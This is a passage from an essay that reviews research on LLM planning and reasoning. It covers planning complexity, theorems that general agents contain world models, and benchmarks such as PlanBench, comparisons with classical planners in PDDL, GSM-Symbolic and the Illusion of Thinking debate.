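Even with written steps, an LLM almost certainly cannot solve every planning problem in a reasonable time. In the basic form of PDDL, deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory and no time limit. Most theorists believe that no algorithm can solve every case of such a problem in polynomial time. Some problems also require very long plans. The Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, takes at least 1,048,575 moves with 20 discs.

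Classical planners and people face the same worst case, so it is not an argument against LLMs in particular. A worst-case result also describes the hardest problems of each size, not how often they come up.

Blocksworld, the family of stacking problems that includes the three-block tower, shows that worst cases can be misleading. Finding some plan is easy for any number of blocks. A planner can move every block that is out of place to the table, starting from the top, and then build the required towers from the bottom up. Each misplaced block moves at most twice, and any plan has to move it at least once, so this plan is at most twice as long as the shortest one.

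Finding the shortest plan is harder than finding any valid plan. Often a block can go straight to its final position, which saves a move. But sometimes several blocks are in each other's way, and one of them has to be put on the table before the rest can move. When many of these groups overlap, choosing which blocks to put on the table can mean comparing an enormous number of combinations. Naresh Gupta and Dana Nau proved in 1992 that finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, so an efficient method that always works probably does not exist. This result cannot explain an LLM's failure on a test that accepts any valid plan. Even if a test requires the shortest plan, its difficulty depends on which problems it contains.

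Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, is PSPACE-complete in general. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models on about the easiest version possible, a single box in a straight corridor. The models still failed once the corridor was long enough, and Sokoban's general difficulty does not explain those failures. Monti and colleagues think the models lost count of the squares, and they explain the decline with the same formula as LeCun.

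### The general-agents theorem

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent good at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have an internal model of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had proposed in 1991 that an intelligent agent could do without one and react to what it sees, because the world is its own best model.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest one. The agent always picks the same action when it has the same history and goal. The most demanding assumption is that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of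 success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have, where δ is its failure rate.

Richens and colleagues recover the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes, and is given a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press a red button and succeed if the door opens at most 6 times in 10 pushes, or press a green button and succeed if the door opens more than 6 times. Red would succeed 35% of the time and green 65%, so a good agent presses green. If the threshold rises to 7, red would succeed 62% of the time, so the agent switches to red. An observer can infer from this switch that the door opens on roughly 70% of pushes, though any figure from about 65% to 74% would produce the same choices. Using more pushes narrows the range. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives a table of what each action does,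 which is a world model in the prevailing sense.

An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. The theorem guarantees that the error in the estimate of a probability P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a probability of one half, a failure rate of 10% and a depth of 101, the error is at most 0.075. Making the goals four times as deep roughly halves this bound. The bound is less informative for rare events: if an accident happens once in 1,000 attempts, the bound at a depth of 101 is about 0.0045 even for a perfect agent, more than four times the accident's probability. An agent could therefore meet the standard without knowing whether such accidents ever happen, which is a concern for robustness. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only the immediate result of its next action needs no model.

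"Contain" here means only that someone could work out the model from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues state that the theorem does not show that the agent uses this model to plan. A vast table like Block's, with a stored action for every history and goal, would also contain a model in this sense. The theorem therefore links competence to information about the world, but it does not establish understanding in the organisation sense.

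The theorem says that if an agent is competent over the right range of goals, its behaviour encodes a model of its environment. It doesn't show that any actual language model is that competent, and nobody has shown this for an LLM in an environment like the real world, which is only partly visible and changes over time. LLMs' uneven abilities make it doubtful, since total failure on one required goal makes the guarantee worthless. In practice, the method for recovering the model from an agent's behaviour may tolerate such failures. Richens and colleagues tested it on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, yet the recovered probabilities were accurate on average, and more so for agents that could handle deeper goals.

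Critics of LLMs can also use the theorem, since it implies that LLMs cannot be general agents if they lack a good model of the world. Richens and colleagues take the result as a reason to build agents with explicit world models, and cite LeCun's design as an example.

### Extensions and objections in 2026

Several papers from 2026 relax the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose partly at random, as LLMs usually do, provided the failure rate is below one half. It also covers agents that cannot see the full state. The proof of this second extension is odd because the best agent makes one informed choice at the start and then moves at random until it happens to meet the goal, perhaps without ever noticing. Cifuentes points out that penalising the agent for taking too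 long might make the result false.

Goyal and Yadav also consider a partly hidden world in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, but they assume that the tester can return the agent to an earlier situation and question it again. That would be easy with a chatbot, because anyone can restart a conversation from the same text, though resetting the world the chatbot is talking about would be much harder.

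*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes that an agent is competent on average rather than at every goal, which is closer to what a benchmark measures. If the agent observes the full state, its choices still reveal an approximate model of the environment. If part of the state is hidden, good performance requires a memory that distinguishes the histories that matter for the agent's predictions, but that performance alone does not reveal how the environment actually works. Nayebi also stresses that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. This seems to me the most useful result for judging LLMs, because it means that any conclusion about their world models depends on the particular tasks at which they succeed.

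*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an objection. It proves that an imperfect agent that looks only at its current state and goal cannot keep its failure rate below any fixed level as goals get deeper. Richens and colleagues had pointed out that even an agent with a high failure rate must have a very accurate model if it can handle deep enough goals, but imperfect agents of this kind never meet that condition. LLM agents also read the record of their past actions, so the proof does not apply to them directly. Lu and colleagues propose certifying an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, which suits systems with uneven abilities. However, their procedure compares the agent's bets with the true probability, so the tester must already know that probability.

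The version closest to language models comes from Google DeepMind, and Richens is a coauthor. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove that an agent that can carry out a range of instructions given in language must have a partial world model, covering the situations where those instructions make sense. They also used LLMs to help a simulated robot arm plan how to move blocks on a table. Asking the LLM to predict the result of every possible action worked poorly. The robot earned higher rewards when the LLM first ruled out actions that would not work, such as grasping a block out of reach, and predicted the results of only the rest.

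## Planning tests with automatically checked answers

None of these theorems reveals how well an actual LLM plans. Researchers have measured that since 2022, mostly with problems written in PDDL.

### How a program checks a plan

A PDDL problem comes in two files. The domain file lists the possible facts and actions for a family of problems, and the task file gives one problem's objects, starting facts and goal. In Blocksworld, a robot hand can take four actions, which are picking up a block from the table, putting a block down on the table, stacking a block on another and unstacking it. Each action has preconditions, which must hold beforehand, and effects, which add some facts and delete others. To stack A on B, the hand must be holding A, and B must be clear, meaning nothing is on top of it. Afterwards A is on B, A is clear and the hand is empty, but B is no longer clear.

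In the three-block problem described earlier, C starts on A, B stands on the table, and the goal is A on B and B on C. Putting B on C first leaves A at the bottom of the stack. Putting A on B first also fails, because B can't go onto C until A comes off again. The plan that works has six actions.

| Action | What must be true first | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unstack C from A | C is on A and clear, hand is empty | Hand holds C, A is clear |
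| 2. Put down C | Hand holds C | C is on the table and clear, hand is empty |
| 3. Pick up B | B is on the table and clear, hand is empty | Hand holds B |
| 4. Stack B on C | Hand holds B, C is clear | B is on C and clear, C is not clear, hand is empty |
| 5. Pick up A | A is on the table and clear, hand is empty | Hand holds A |
| 6. Stack A on B | Hand holds A, B is clear | A is on B and clear, B is not clear, hand is empty |

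The checker starts with the list of initial facts, confirms that the first action's preconditions are on it, updates the list and moves on to the next action. After the last action, it checks that the goal is on the list. If a model's plan leaves out the step of putting C down, the check fails at the step of picking up B, because the hand is full. A valid plan needs at least six actions, since all three blocks have to move and each move takes two.

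### PlanBench and Mystery Blocksworld

In 2022 Karthik Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues released the first version of PlanBench, which presents problems of this kind in English. Versions of GPT-3 solved a few per cent of the Blocksworld problems at the time, and in 2023 GPT-4 solved about a third.

The researchers suspected that GPT-4 solved even this third of the problems because its training data contained many descriptions of stacked blocks. So they used Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules but disguises the names. As *AlgoPilot* (2026) describes it, the actions have names such as "attack", "succumb" and "overcome", and the model has to infer what they do from their preconditions and effects. The six-action plan becomes "feast C from A, succumb C, attack B, overcome B on C, attack A, overcome A on B". GPT-4's score fell below 5%, though the disguise makes no difference to a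 classical planner.

This was good evidence that GPT-4 depended on familiar words. It was weaker evidence about planning, because "attack" suggests a meaning that the model has to ignore, and people would probably do worse with such words too. Some later researchers used random strings instead.

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and Valmeekam's group tested it within weeks. It solved 97.8% of the plain Blocksworld problems but only 52.8% of the disguised ones. On larger problems, with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 actions, it solved about 24%. Plain Blocksworld had been the standard evidence that LLMs couldn't plan, but o1-preview left few of its problems unsolved. Critics who then pointed to the disguised version had already been using it for two years, so they weren't really changing their standard.

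Other domains were harder for the same generation of models. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (July 2025) compared nine LLMs with the classical planner Fast Downward across several PDDL domains. The best two LLMs, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode, each solved 63.4% of the problems. The models struggled most when a plan had to coordinate scarce resources.

### A model that proposes and a program that checks

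Kambhampati concluded that LLMs can't plan but can help with planning. In 2024 he and his colleagues proposed a design called LLM-Modulo, in which the model drafts a plan and a checker tests it. If the plan fails, the software turns the checker's error report into a new prompt, and the model tries again. The software releases only plans that pass, so every released plan is correct if the PDDL description is, but the loop may never produce one. The checker has to be a separate program because his group had found that letting a model criticise its own plans could make the results worse.

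The loop can help a lot. Monti and colleagues cite results in which o1-preview solved 10–12% of Sokoban puzzles on its own and about 43% in an LLM-Modulo setting, at a much higher cost.

LLM-Modulo makes sense whether or not Kambhampati is right about LLMs. Even if a model got 98% of its plans right, a program that caught the other 2% would be useful. But the program needs a formal description of the task, and nobody has written one for most things people want planned.

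### Frontier models against classical planners

The strongest evidence against Kambhampati's conclusion comes from researchers in his own field. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. They have since added results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model. Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt at each task and no tools. The validation program VAL checked every plan. Three classical planners, including two winners from that competition, had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

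The tasks were far bigger than PlanBench's, whose Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and can each be solved in 16 actions or fewer. Some of the new tasks have hundreds of blocks, up to 477, and plans of more than 1,000 actions.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, and the best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, about the same as LAMA, the baseline in earlier studies. GPT-3.5 had solved none and GPT-4.1 only 20, and Corrêa and colleagues attribute the jump to GPT-5 to training for reasoning. They also replaced every name with a random string and ran all the tasks again.

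| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised | GPT-5 | GPT-5, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld* | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Floortile* (robots painting tiles) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Sokoban* | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Transport* | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Childsnack (sandwiches and allergies) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Miconic (lifts) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
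| Rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| All 360 tasks | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

\* Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the domain through the disguise.

Gemini's lead of 11 tasks is too small to mean much when each model had one attempt, and a planner with more time or memory might close it. But even if LLMs only match the planner, the claim that they cannot plan is hard to defend.

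Recognising domains from training does not seem to explain Gemini's success on the disguised tasks. Corrêa and colleagues read its written reasoning and found that it consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, but never the other four domains. If its success depended on recognition, disguising the names should have hurt it much more in those four. Instead, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the unrecognised ones, where it still beat Scorpion Maidu's 129. However, a model may recognise a domain without writing that down, and differences this small are partly noise, since Gemini's score in Transport rose when the names were disguised.

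GPT-5, by contrast, lost a larger share of its solved tasks in the four domains that Gemini recognised, which include the famous puzzles. When the names were disguised, it lost 30 of 73 solved tasks in those domains and 23 of 132 in the others. Corrêa and colleagues did not report whether GPT-5 recognised any domains, but the pattern would make sense if it relied on familiarity with well-known puzzles and lost that help without the names. Dependence on names was a real weakness of LLMs, but it seems to have shrunk a great deal between two leading models released a few months apart.

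Familiar names still help models plan, though. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed the facts in Blocksworld step by step, and the share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% with everything renamed. The model they tested never refused a problem, but it wrote more malformed or impossible actions as more names were replaced. In the study by Corrêa and colleagues, even Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote far more reasoning on tasks with disguised names than on plain ones, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

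### Where the models win and lose

The models did best in the Spanner domain. A worker walks along a one-way path to a gate with loose nuts, picking up spanners on the way, and each spanner can tighten only one nut. A person sees at once that the worker should pick up enough spanners before reaching the gate. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks, while LAMA solved only 15.

Gemini did worst in Rovers, where it solved 16 tasks and LAMA solved 34, perhaps because the plans have to coordinate up to 29 vehicles that collect samples, take pictures and send back data. Gemini also trailed in Sokoban, where a single bad push can make the puzzle impossible and there is no simple method to follow. Its nine failures in Miconic are more surprising, because carrying passengers by lift is easy. All three classical planners solved every task, and it can be done by fetching one passenger at a time.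 The most likely cause is compounding error, since there are up to 470 passengers.

The models thus seem to do best where one general method solves every task in the domain. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and built the towers from there, which avoids search. The model may have retrieved this method from its training data, as someone who agrees with Kambhampati could argue, but it still has to apply the method correctly to hundreds of blocks in a new arrangement. That takes a good deal more than the approximate plan retrieval he described in 2024.

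Several of the valid plans had more than 200 actions, and GPT-5 found one for Miconic with 1,729. To have a 50% chance of completing a plan that long without a mistake, a model needs about a 99.96% chance of getting each action right.

The language models need far more computing resources than the classical planners, which ran on a single processor core and typically took seconds on the tasks they solved. DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 tasks, needs over 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run. For anyone who already has a PDDL file, a planner is normally the better choice. The models also don't guarantee that a plan is valid or that it is the shortest, and VAL can check only its validity.

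### Why other tests give lower scores

Low scores on three other tests appear to contradict these results. The reasons for the low scores differ from test to test.

The most striking failure is in SokoBench, where Monti and colleagues found that accuracy declined once one-box corridor puzzles needed more than about 25 moves. They suggested that this reflects a fundamental limit on planning ahead. They tested DeepSeek R1, GPT-oss-120B and GPT-5-mini, all available by August 2025 and weaker than Gemini 3.1 Pro. But in the study by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 solved 15 of 45 Sokoban tasks with as many as 78 boxes, so the models' age can't fully explain the failure in SokoBench.

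The bigger difference is how the models received the puzzle. A PDDL file lists the squares and which ones are adjacent. SokoBench gives a drawing made of characters, and the model has to count a long row of identical ones. Monti and colleagues also ran a version in which GPT-5-mini only had to translate the drawing into PDDL, after which a classical planner found the moves. Results improved modestly. The translation contained a syntax error in only 7 of 320 runs, but it often described a corridor of the wrong length, so the planner solved the wrong puzzle. Since the failures persisted when a sound planner did the planning, they are better evidence of a problem with reading and counting than with planning.

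Scoring also contributed, because Monti and colleagues accepted only the exact sequence of moves. The goal was at the end of the corridor, and walking into a wall does nothing in ordinary Sokoban, so a model that wrote one push too many would still have won the game. A strict PDDL checker would have rejected that answer too. The researchers also capped the output at 32,768 tokens, and on long corridors the models often hit the cap while repeating the same step.

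*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) breaks planning down into eight types of question that classical planners answer as they search. It has 1,040 questions from 13 domains. In one type, the model must list every action that is possible now. At the start of the three-block problem, the possible actions are unstacking C from A and picking up B, and a model that omits one of these or adds another scores zero. In another type, the model must name a landmark, which is a fact that must become true at some point in every plan, such as A being clear.

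The best model overall, o1-preview, scored 89% on predicting the effects of an action and 80% on choosing an action that brings the goal closer. It scored only 44% on listing the possible actions and 12% on naming an action that could never become possible. Kokel and colleagues (2026) conclude that even the best models are still very far from planning reliably.

That conclusion was out of date by the time of the conference, because the newest models tested were OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss models from August 2025. The scoring was also harsh, and partial credit would have raised o1-preview's score from 44% to 57%. o1-preview correctly identified the first faulty step in a plan 26% of the time, but 86% of its wrong answers were off by one, so it had probably often found the fault and miscounted. Most models could write only 1,000 tokens, which is very little for a reasoning model. DeepSeek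 R1 scored 5% on listing actions, while DeepSeek V3, which does not write long chains of reasoning, scored 21%.

The task is also less closely tied to planning than it looks. A classical planner needs the full list of possible actions so that it won't miss a solution, but someone writing a plan needs only one good action at a time. o1-preview failed most of the listing questions even though it had solved nearly all of PlanBench's Blocksworld problems. A low score on ACPBench Hard therefore mainly shows that a model would make a poor component for a classical planner.

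One result from this test gives sceptics more support. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, reran it on open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, with up to 27 billion parameters. Larger models and longer reasoning did better on questions about what a single action requires and changes, but hardly any better on questions about landmarks and what can ever be reached. Software that prompted the model to keep written lists of visited states and dead ends didn't help either. This pattern would be a real limit to scaling if it also held for frontier models, but 27 billion parameters is too small to extrapolate from with much confidence.

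*PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) is the hardest of the three to dismiss. It contains 467 planning problems based on ordinary work, such as staff rotas, deliveries and emergency response. The best model, GPT-5.4, satisfied 92% of the individual requirements but produced a fully correct plan for only 63% of the problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same model that outdid the classical planners, produced one for 53%, so a difference in models does not explain the gap between the two studies.

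Part of the difficulty comes from the task. The problems are written in prose and combine many kinds of constraint, and if a problem has a best solution, the plan has to reach it. Most failures were wrong calculations or assignments, and few were formatting errors. GPT-5.4 solved 63% of the problems with two to six requirements and 40% of those with 15 or more.

The scoring probably accounts for some of the rest. PlanningBench uses another language model, GPT-oss-120B, to check each plan against a list of requirements. If it wrongly failed 2% of the requirements that a plan had met, it would reject about 18% of perfect plans with ten requirements. It could also pass bad plans. The 63% score is therefore less reliable than the count of 245 tasks that VAL confirmed, though PlanningBench's tasks are closer to what people want planned.

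Zhao and colleagues also trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on 300 of their problems, using reinforcement learning. This raised its share of fully correct plans on TravelPlanner, a separate test of holiday planning, from 29% to 47%. Such a large improvement from so little data suggests that the original score was not a fixed limit.

### Results from late 2026

The best models can now solve sliding puzzles that need more than 25 moves, so 25 moves is no longer a general limit for LLMs, if it ever was. Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, asked models to solve a four-by-four board of numbered tiles with one gap, writing out the entire solution in one response without tools. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 each solved the puzzle in all 1,200 attempts, including 240 on boards that need at least 50 or 60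 moves. The much older Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 12% of its attempts on those boards.

The models were much worse at finding short solutions, although the prompt asked for the shortest. On the main set of boards, which need 10 to 40 moves, Astra found a shortest solution in 26.7% of its attempts and Opus 5.5 in 10.1%. On boards that needed 40 moves, Astra typically used more than 60.

This is more surprising than it sounds, because Cheng and Ling used only boards whose shortest solutions never move a tile away from its place. Each move shifts one tile by one square, so the tiles' distances from their places add up to a minimum number of moves. To be certain of the shortest solution, the researchers kept only boards that can be solved in exactly that number, which is possible only if every move brings a tile closer to its place. Perfect completion of these boards therefore does not prove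 that the models can handle puzzles that need a temporary step backwards.

Other spatial problems are still hard. *MindTopo* (2026) tests reasoning about knots, enclosures and similar properties of shape. GPT-6 Astra solved 82% of the easy planning episodes, on which people scored almost 100%, and 18% of the hard ones. Since the models are of the same generation, the difference from the sliding-puzzle results must come from the problems.

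Models also show weaknesses when they have to act and when no plan exists. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) described 50 tasks in prose and checked the answers against PDDL files that the models never saw. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote a complete plan in advance. When agents carried out actions one by one, and a single impossible action ended the attempt, the best result was 40%.

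Acting should have been no harder than planning, because an agent could have written the whole plan before carrying it out, and could also have checked the state of the world before each step. The agents mostly acted without checking. They also recognised fewer than 10% of the ten unsolvable tasks as unsolvable. In 2024, o1-preview did better, identifying 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld problems, but that is still poor for anyone who needs to know when a schedule can't work. The four models in the study included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small model from early 2025, so newer models may well do better. The study by Corrêa and colleagues doesn't show whether they do, because it gave credit only for valid plans.

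### Guaranteeing the shortest plan

LLMs can't guarantee that their own plans are the shortest possible, but they can now help classical planners do so. These planners find shortest plans with A* search, which repeatedly explores the state with the lowest sum of actions taken so far and estimated actions remaining. If the estimate is never too high, any plan A* returns is a shortest one. A good estimate greatly reduces the searching needed, but until recently an expert had to write one for each domain and prove that it was never too high.

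In *LeanPlan*, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) gave this job to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For the lift domain, the model counted two actions for each waiting passenger (getting in and getting out), one for each passenger already aboard, and one for each other floor where the lift still has to stop. With two people waiting, one aboard and four other floors to visit, at least nine actions remain. The model also had to write a proof in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step, so the result did not depend on trusting the model.

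It succeeded in all 13 domains tested. Three were new and had never been public, which rules out contamination in those three. LeanPlan found guaranteed shortest plans for 281 of 900 competition tasks, against 221 for the leading planner Scorpion, and for 67 of 270 tasks in the new domains, against 51. The comparison slightly favours LeanPlan because Scorpion, unlike LeanPlan, works on any domain without preparation.

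This is close to what Kambhampati recommended, where a model proposes plans and a program checks them, but here the model only has to propose a way of searching for a plan. When Cheng and Ling asked the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to solve sliding puzzles on its own, it never found the shortest solution in 960 attempts on the main boards.

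## Tests that alter a familiar problem

One way to test understanding is to take a problem that a model can solve, change a detail that shouldn't matter, and check whether the model still solves it. Disguising the action names in a planning problem is one example. Another is changing the kiwis in an arithmetic problem to plums, which wouldn't affect anyone who understood the arithmetic. If the model fails the changed problem, it was probably relying on patterns learned from similar text.

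Suppose Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. The altered problem adds that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. The total is still 190 because size doesn't affect the count, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five and answered 185. Llama3-8B, a small open model, made the same mistake.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), by a team mostly at Apple, is an example of a test that alters familiar problems. The logic of such tests is appealing, but altering a problem can also make it harder or less clear, so how to interpret a drop in performance depends on what the tester changed.

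### New names, new numbers and irrelevant details

Mirzadeh and colleagues started with GSM8K, a popular set of school maths questions that need only basic arithmetic. They turned 100 of the questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each one 50 times. In another version, they added a clause that looked relevant but wasn't. They tested 25 models, and these five show the range.

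| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

When Mirzadeh and colleagues published their study in 2024, changing the names and numbers in a problem hardly affected the best models, though this had once been cited as a failure. Smaller models' scores fell more, but even those drops are disputable because the original score rests on only 100 questions and could easily be a few points off. Mirzadeh and colleagues found most of the drops statistically significant, but they treated the original score as exact. When Desi Ivanova and colleagues allowed for its uncertainty, they found that those drops were not significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this follows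 from the assumptions Ivanova's group made, but they don't share those assumptions.

There is no such doubt about the effect of irrelevant clauses, which reduced GPT-4o's right answers by a third. The model can't have been repeating memorised answers, because it did just as well with new numbers. More likely, it had learned that a number in a school maths problem is there for a reason. Mirzadeh and colleagues also gave two small models eight worked examples in which the extra clause should be ignored, but this didn't help.

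Some of the clauses are more ambiguous than the one about small kiwis. One question asks how much more ten loaves at $9 cost than ten muffins at $3, "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini wrongly left out the donated items and answered $39. A pupil might also wonder why the question mentions the donation. o1-preview also used last year's prices on a less ambiguous question, which gave today's prices, asked what Liam should pay now, and mentioned that prices had been 10% lower last year.

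Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that LLMs imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically, and that more training data would not fix this. Their results cast some doubt on the second claim if reinforcement learning counts as scaling. When an irrelevant clause was added to the problems, o1-preview, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, kept 81% of its right answers, while GPT-4o kept 66%.

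Irrelevant details still lowered language models' accuracy in August 2026, at least on harder questions. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) assembled 60 graduate microeconomics problems and added to each a passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but did not change the answer. Across 38 models, accuracy fell from 59% to 46%, and 37 of them did worse. The worst-affected model lost 27 percentage points. Qwen3.7 Max, the most accurate model, was among the least affected.

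Reasoning seems to offer some protection. Models that reason by default fell from 66.5% to 55.1%, losing 17% of their right answers, while models with no reasoning mode fell from 44.3% to 30.4%, losing 31%. However, only five models had no reasoning mode. Akimitsu concludes that reasoning offers no protection, because the two groups lost 11 and 14 percentage points, a difference that could be chance. Another 16 models could reason but didn't at their default settings, so the overall average probably understates what users could get from these models.

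Because the problems were private, memorised answers are unlikely to explain the drop. For the same reason, few outsiders have checked whether every added passage is irrelevant, though Akimitsu shares the problems with researchers on request. The models' final answers still followed from their written reasoning about as often as before. The wrong reasoning was quite coherent, so someone who checked only for coherence would have missed the mistake.

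### Larger versions of the same puzzle

A tester can also keep a puzzle's rules and make it bigger. The best-known study of this kind is *The Illusion of Thinking*, by another Apple team (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). It used Blocksworld, the Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces on a single row must swap sides by sliding into a gap or jumping over each other. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

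The reasoning models did well on small puzzles but failed almost completely on larger ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi nearly every time with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but almost never with eight, which takes 255. It also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models wrote less reasoning, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt made little difference.

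Newspapers reported the study as a blow to the industry's hopes, and a reply appeared within days. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the models' failures on the design of the tests. The Tower of Hanoi takes 2^n − 1 moves with n discs, so 15 discs take 32,767. At about ten tokens a move, the answer would need some 328,000 tokens, about five times the limit of 64,000. One model's output included the sentence, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here."

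Lawsen also pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues had included such puzzles and marked the models wrong for not solving them. Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would print the moves for Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs. They nearly always succeeded, using under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials to give a reliable success rate.

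Lawsen was right about River Crossing. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 discs. They kept their conclusion because the models had failed on much smaller puzzles. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40, well before the token limit. Lawsen acknowledges that the models failed well before the limit, and thinks they misjudged how much they could write. That could explain why a model left its list of moves unfinished, but it doesn't explain well why the model made a wrong move 40 steps in.

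As for the program, Shojaee and colleagues reply that standard solutions to these puzzles are probably in the training data. I think they're right, since the Tower of Hanoi is a textbook programming exercise. But the program still shows that the models could produce a working method, so their trouble was in carrying it out. Shojaee and colleagues also found that supplying the method didn't help, which supports this conclusion.

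They also cite the Chinese room as a reason for not allowing tools, because a system can use a tool well without understanding the problem. This is an odd argument to use against tools, since Searle would have said that a model could also list every move correctly by itself without understanding the problem.

### Later attempts at the same puzzles

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep output limits from affecting the Tower of Hanoi results, they asked for only a few moves at a time, then started a new prompt from the resulting position. The model still began to fail at about eight discs. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling with as few as four. The two copies mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without making progress.

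River Crossing results changed a lot once every puzzle had a solution, and the number of moves turned out to be a poor guide to difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which needs nearly 200 crossings. The hardest puzzles had only four or five pairs and a boat for three. This makes sense because one pair can stay in a four-seat boat and ferry the others over one pair at a time, a routine that three seats don't allow.

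By 2026, researchers had got models to solve far larger puzzles than those they failed in the Apple study, but mostly by changing how the models worked. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes over a million moves, without an error. Their software supplied the method, used a separate model call for each move and chose the move by a vote among several answers. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, used a similar arrangement for Checker Jumping. When the votes disagreed, the software asked the models to work out the next eight moves before choosing one. GPT-5.2 solved puzzles with 17 pieces a side, which take 323 moves, in 80% of runs. The models of 2025 had failed with four a side, which takes 24 moves.

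These results show that current models can carry out a very long procedure if a harness divides it up, but they don't show that a model could do so alone or find the method. The planning tests described earlier are better evidence of those abilities, because the models wrote whole solutions in one response without tools, including for large Blocksworld tasks and for problems that took hundreds of moves. Current models have therefore overcome the Blocksworld failure, and the claim that reasoning models in general break down after a hundred moves or so no longer holds. It is less clear how the newest models would do on the hardest small River Crossing puzzles, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most trouble.

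### Correct definitions and wrong applications

Another way to alter a problem is to ask for the same knowledge in a different form. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models then had to recognise examples of each concept, produce their own and edit others.

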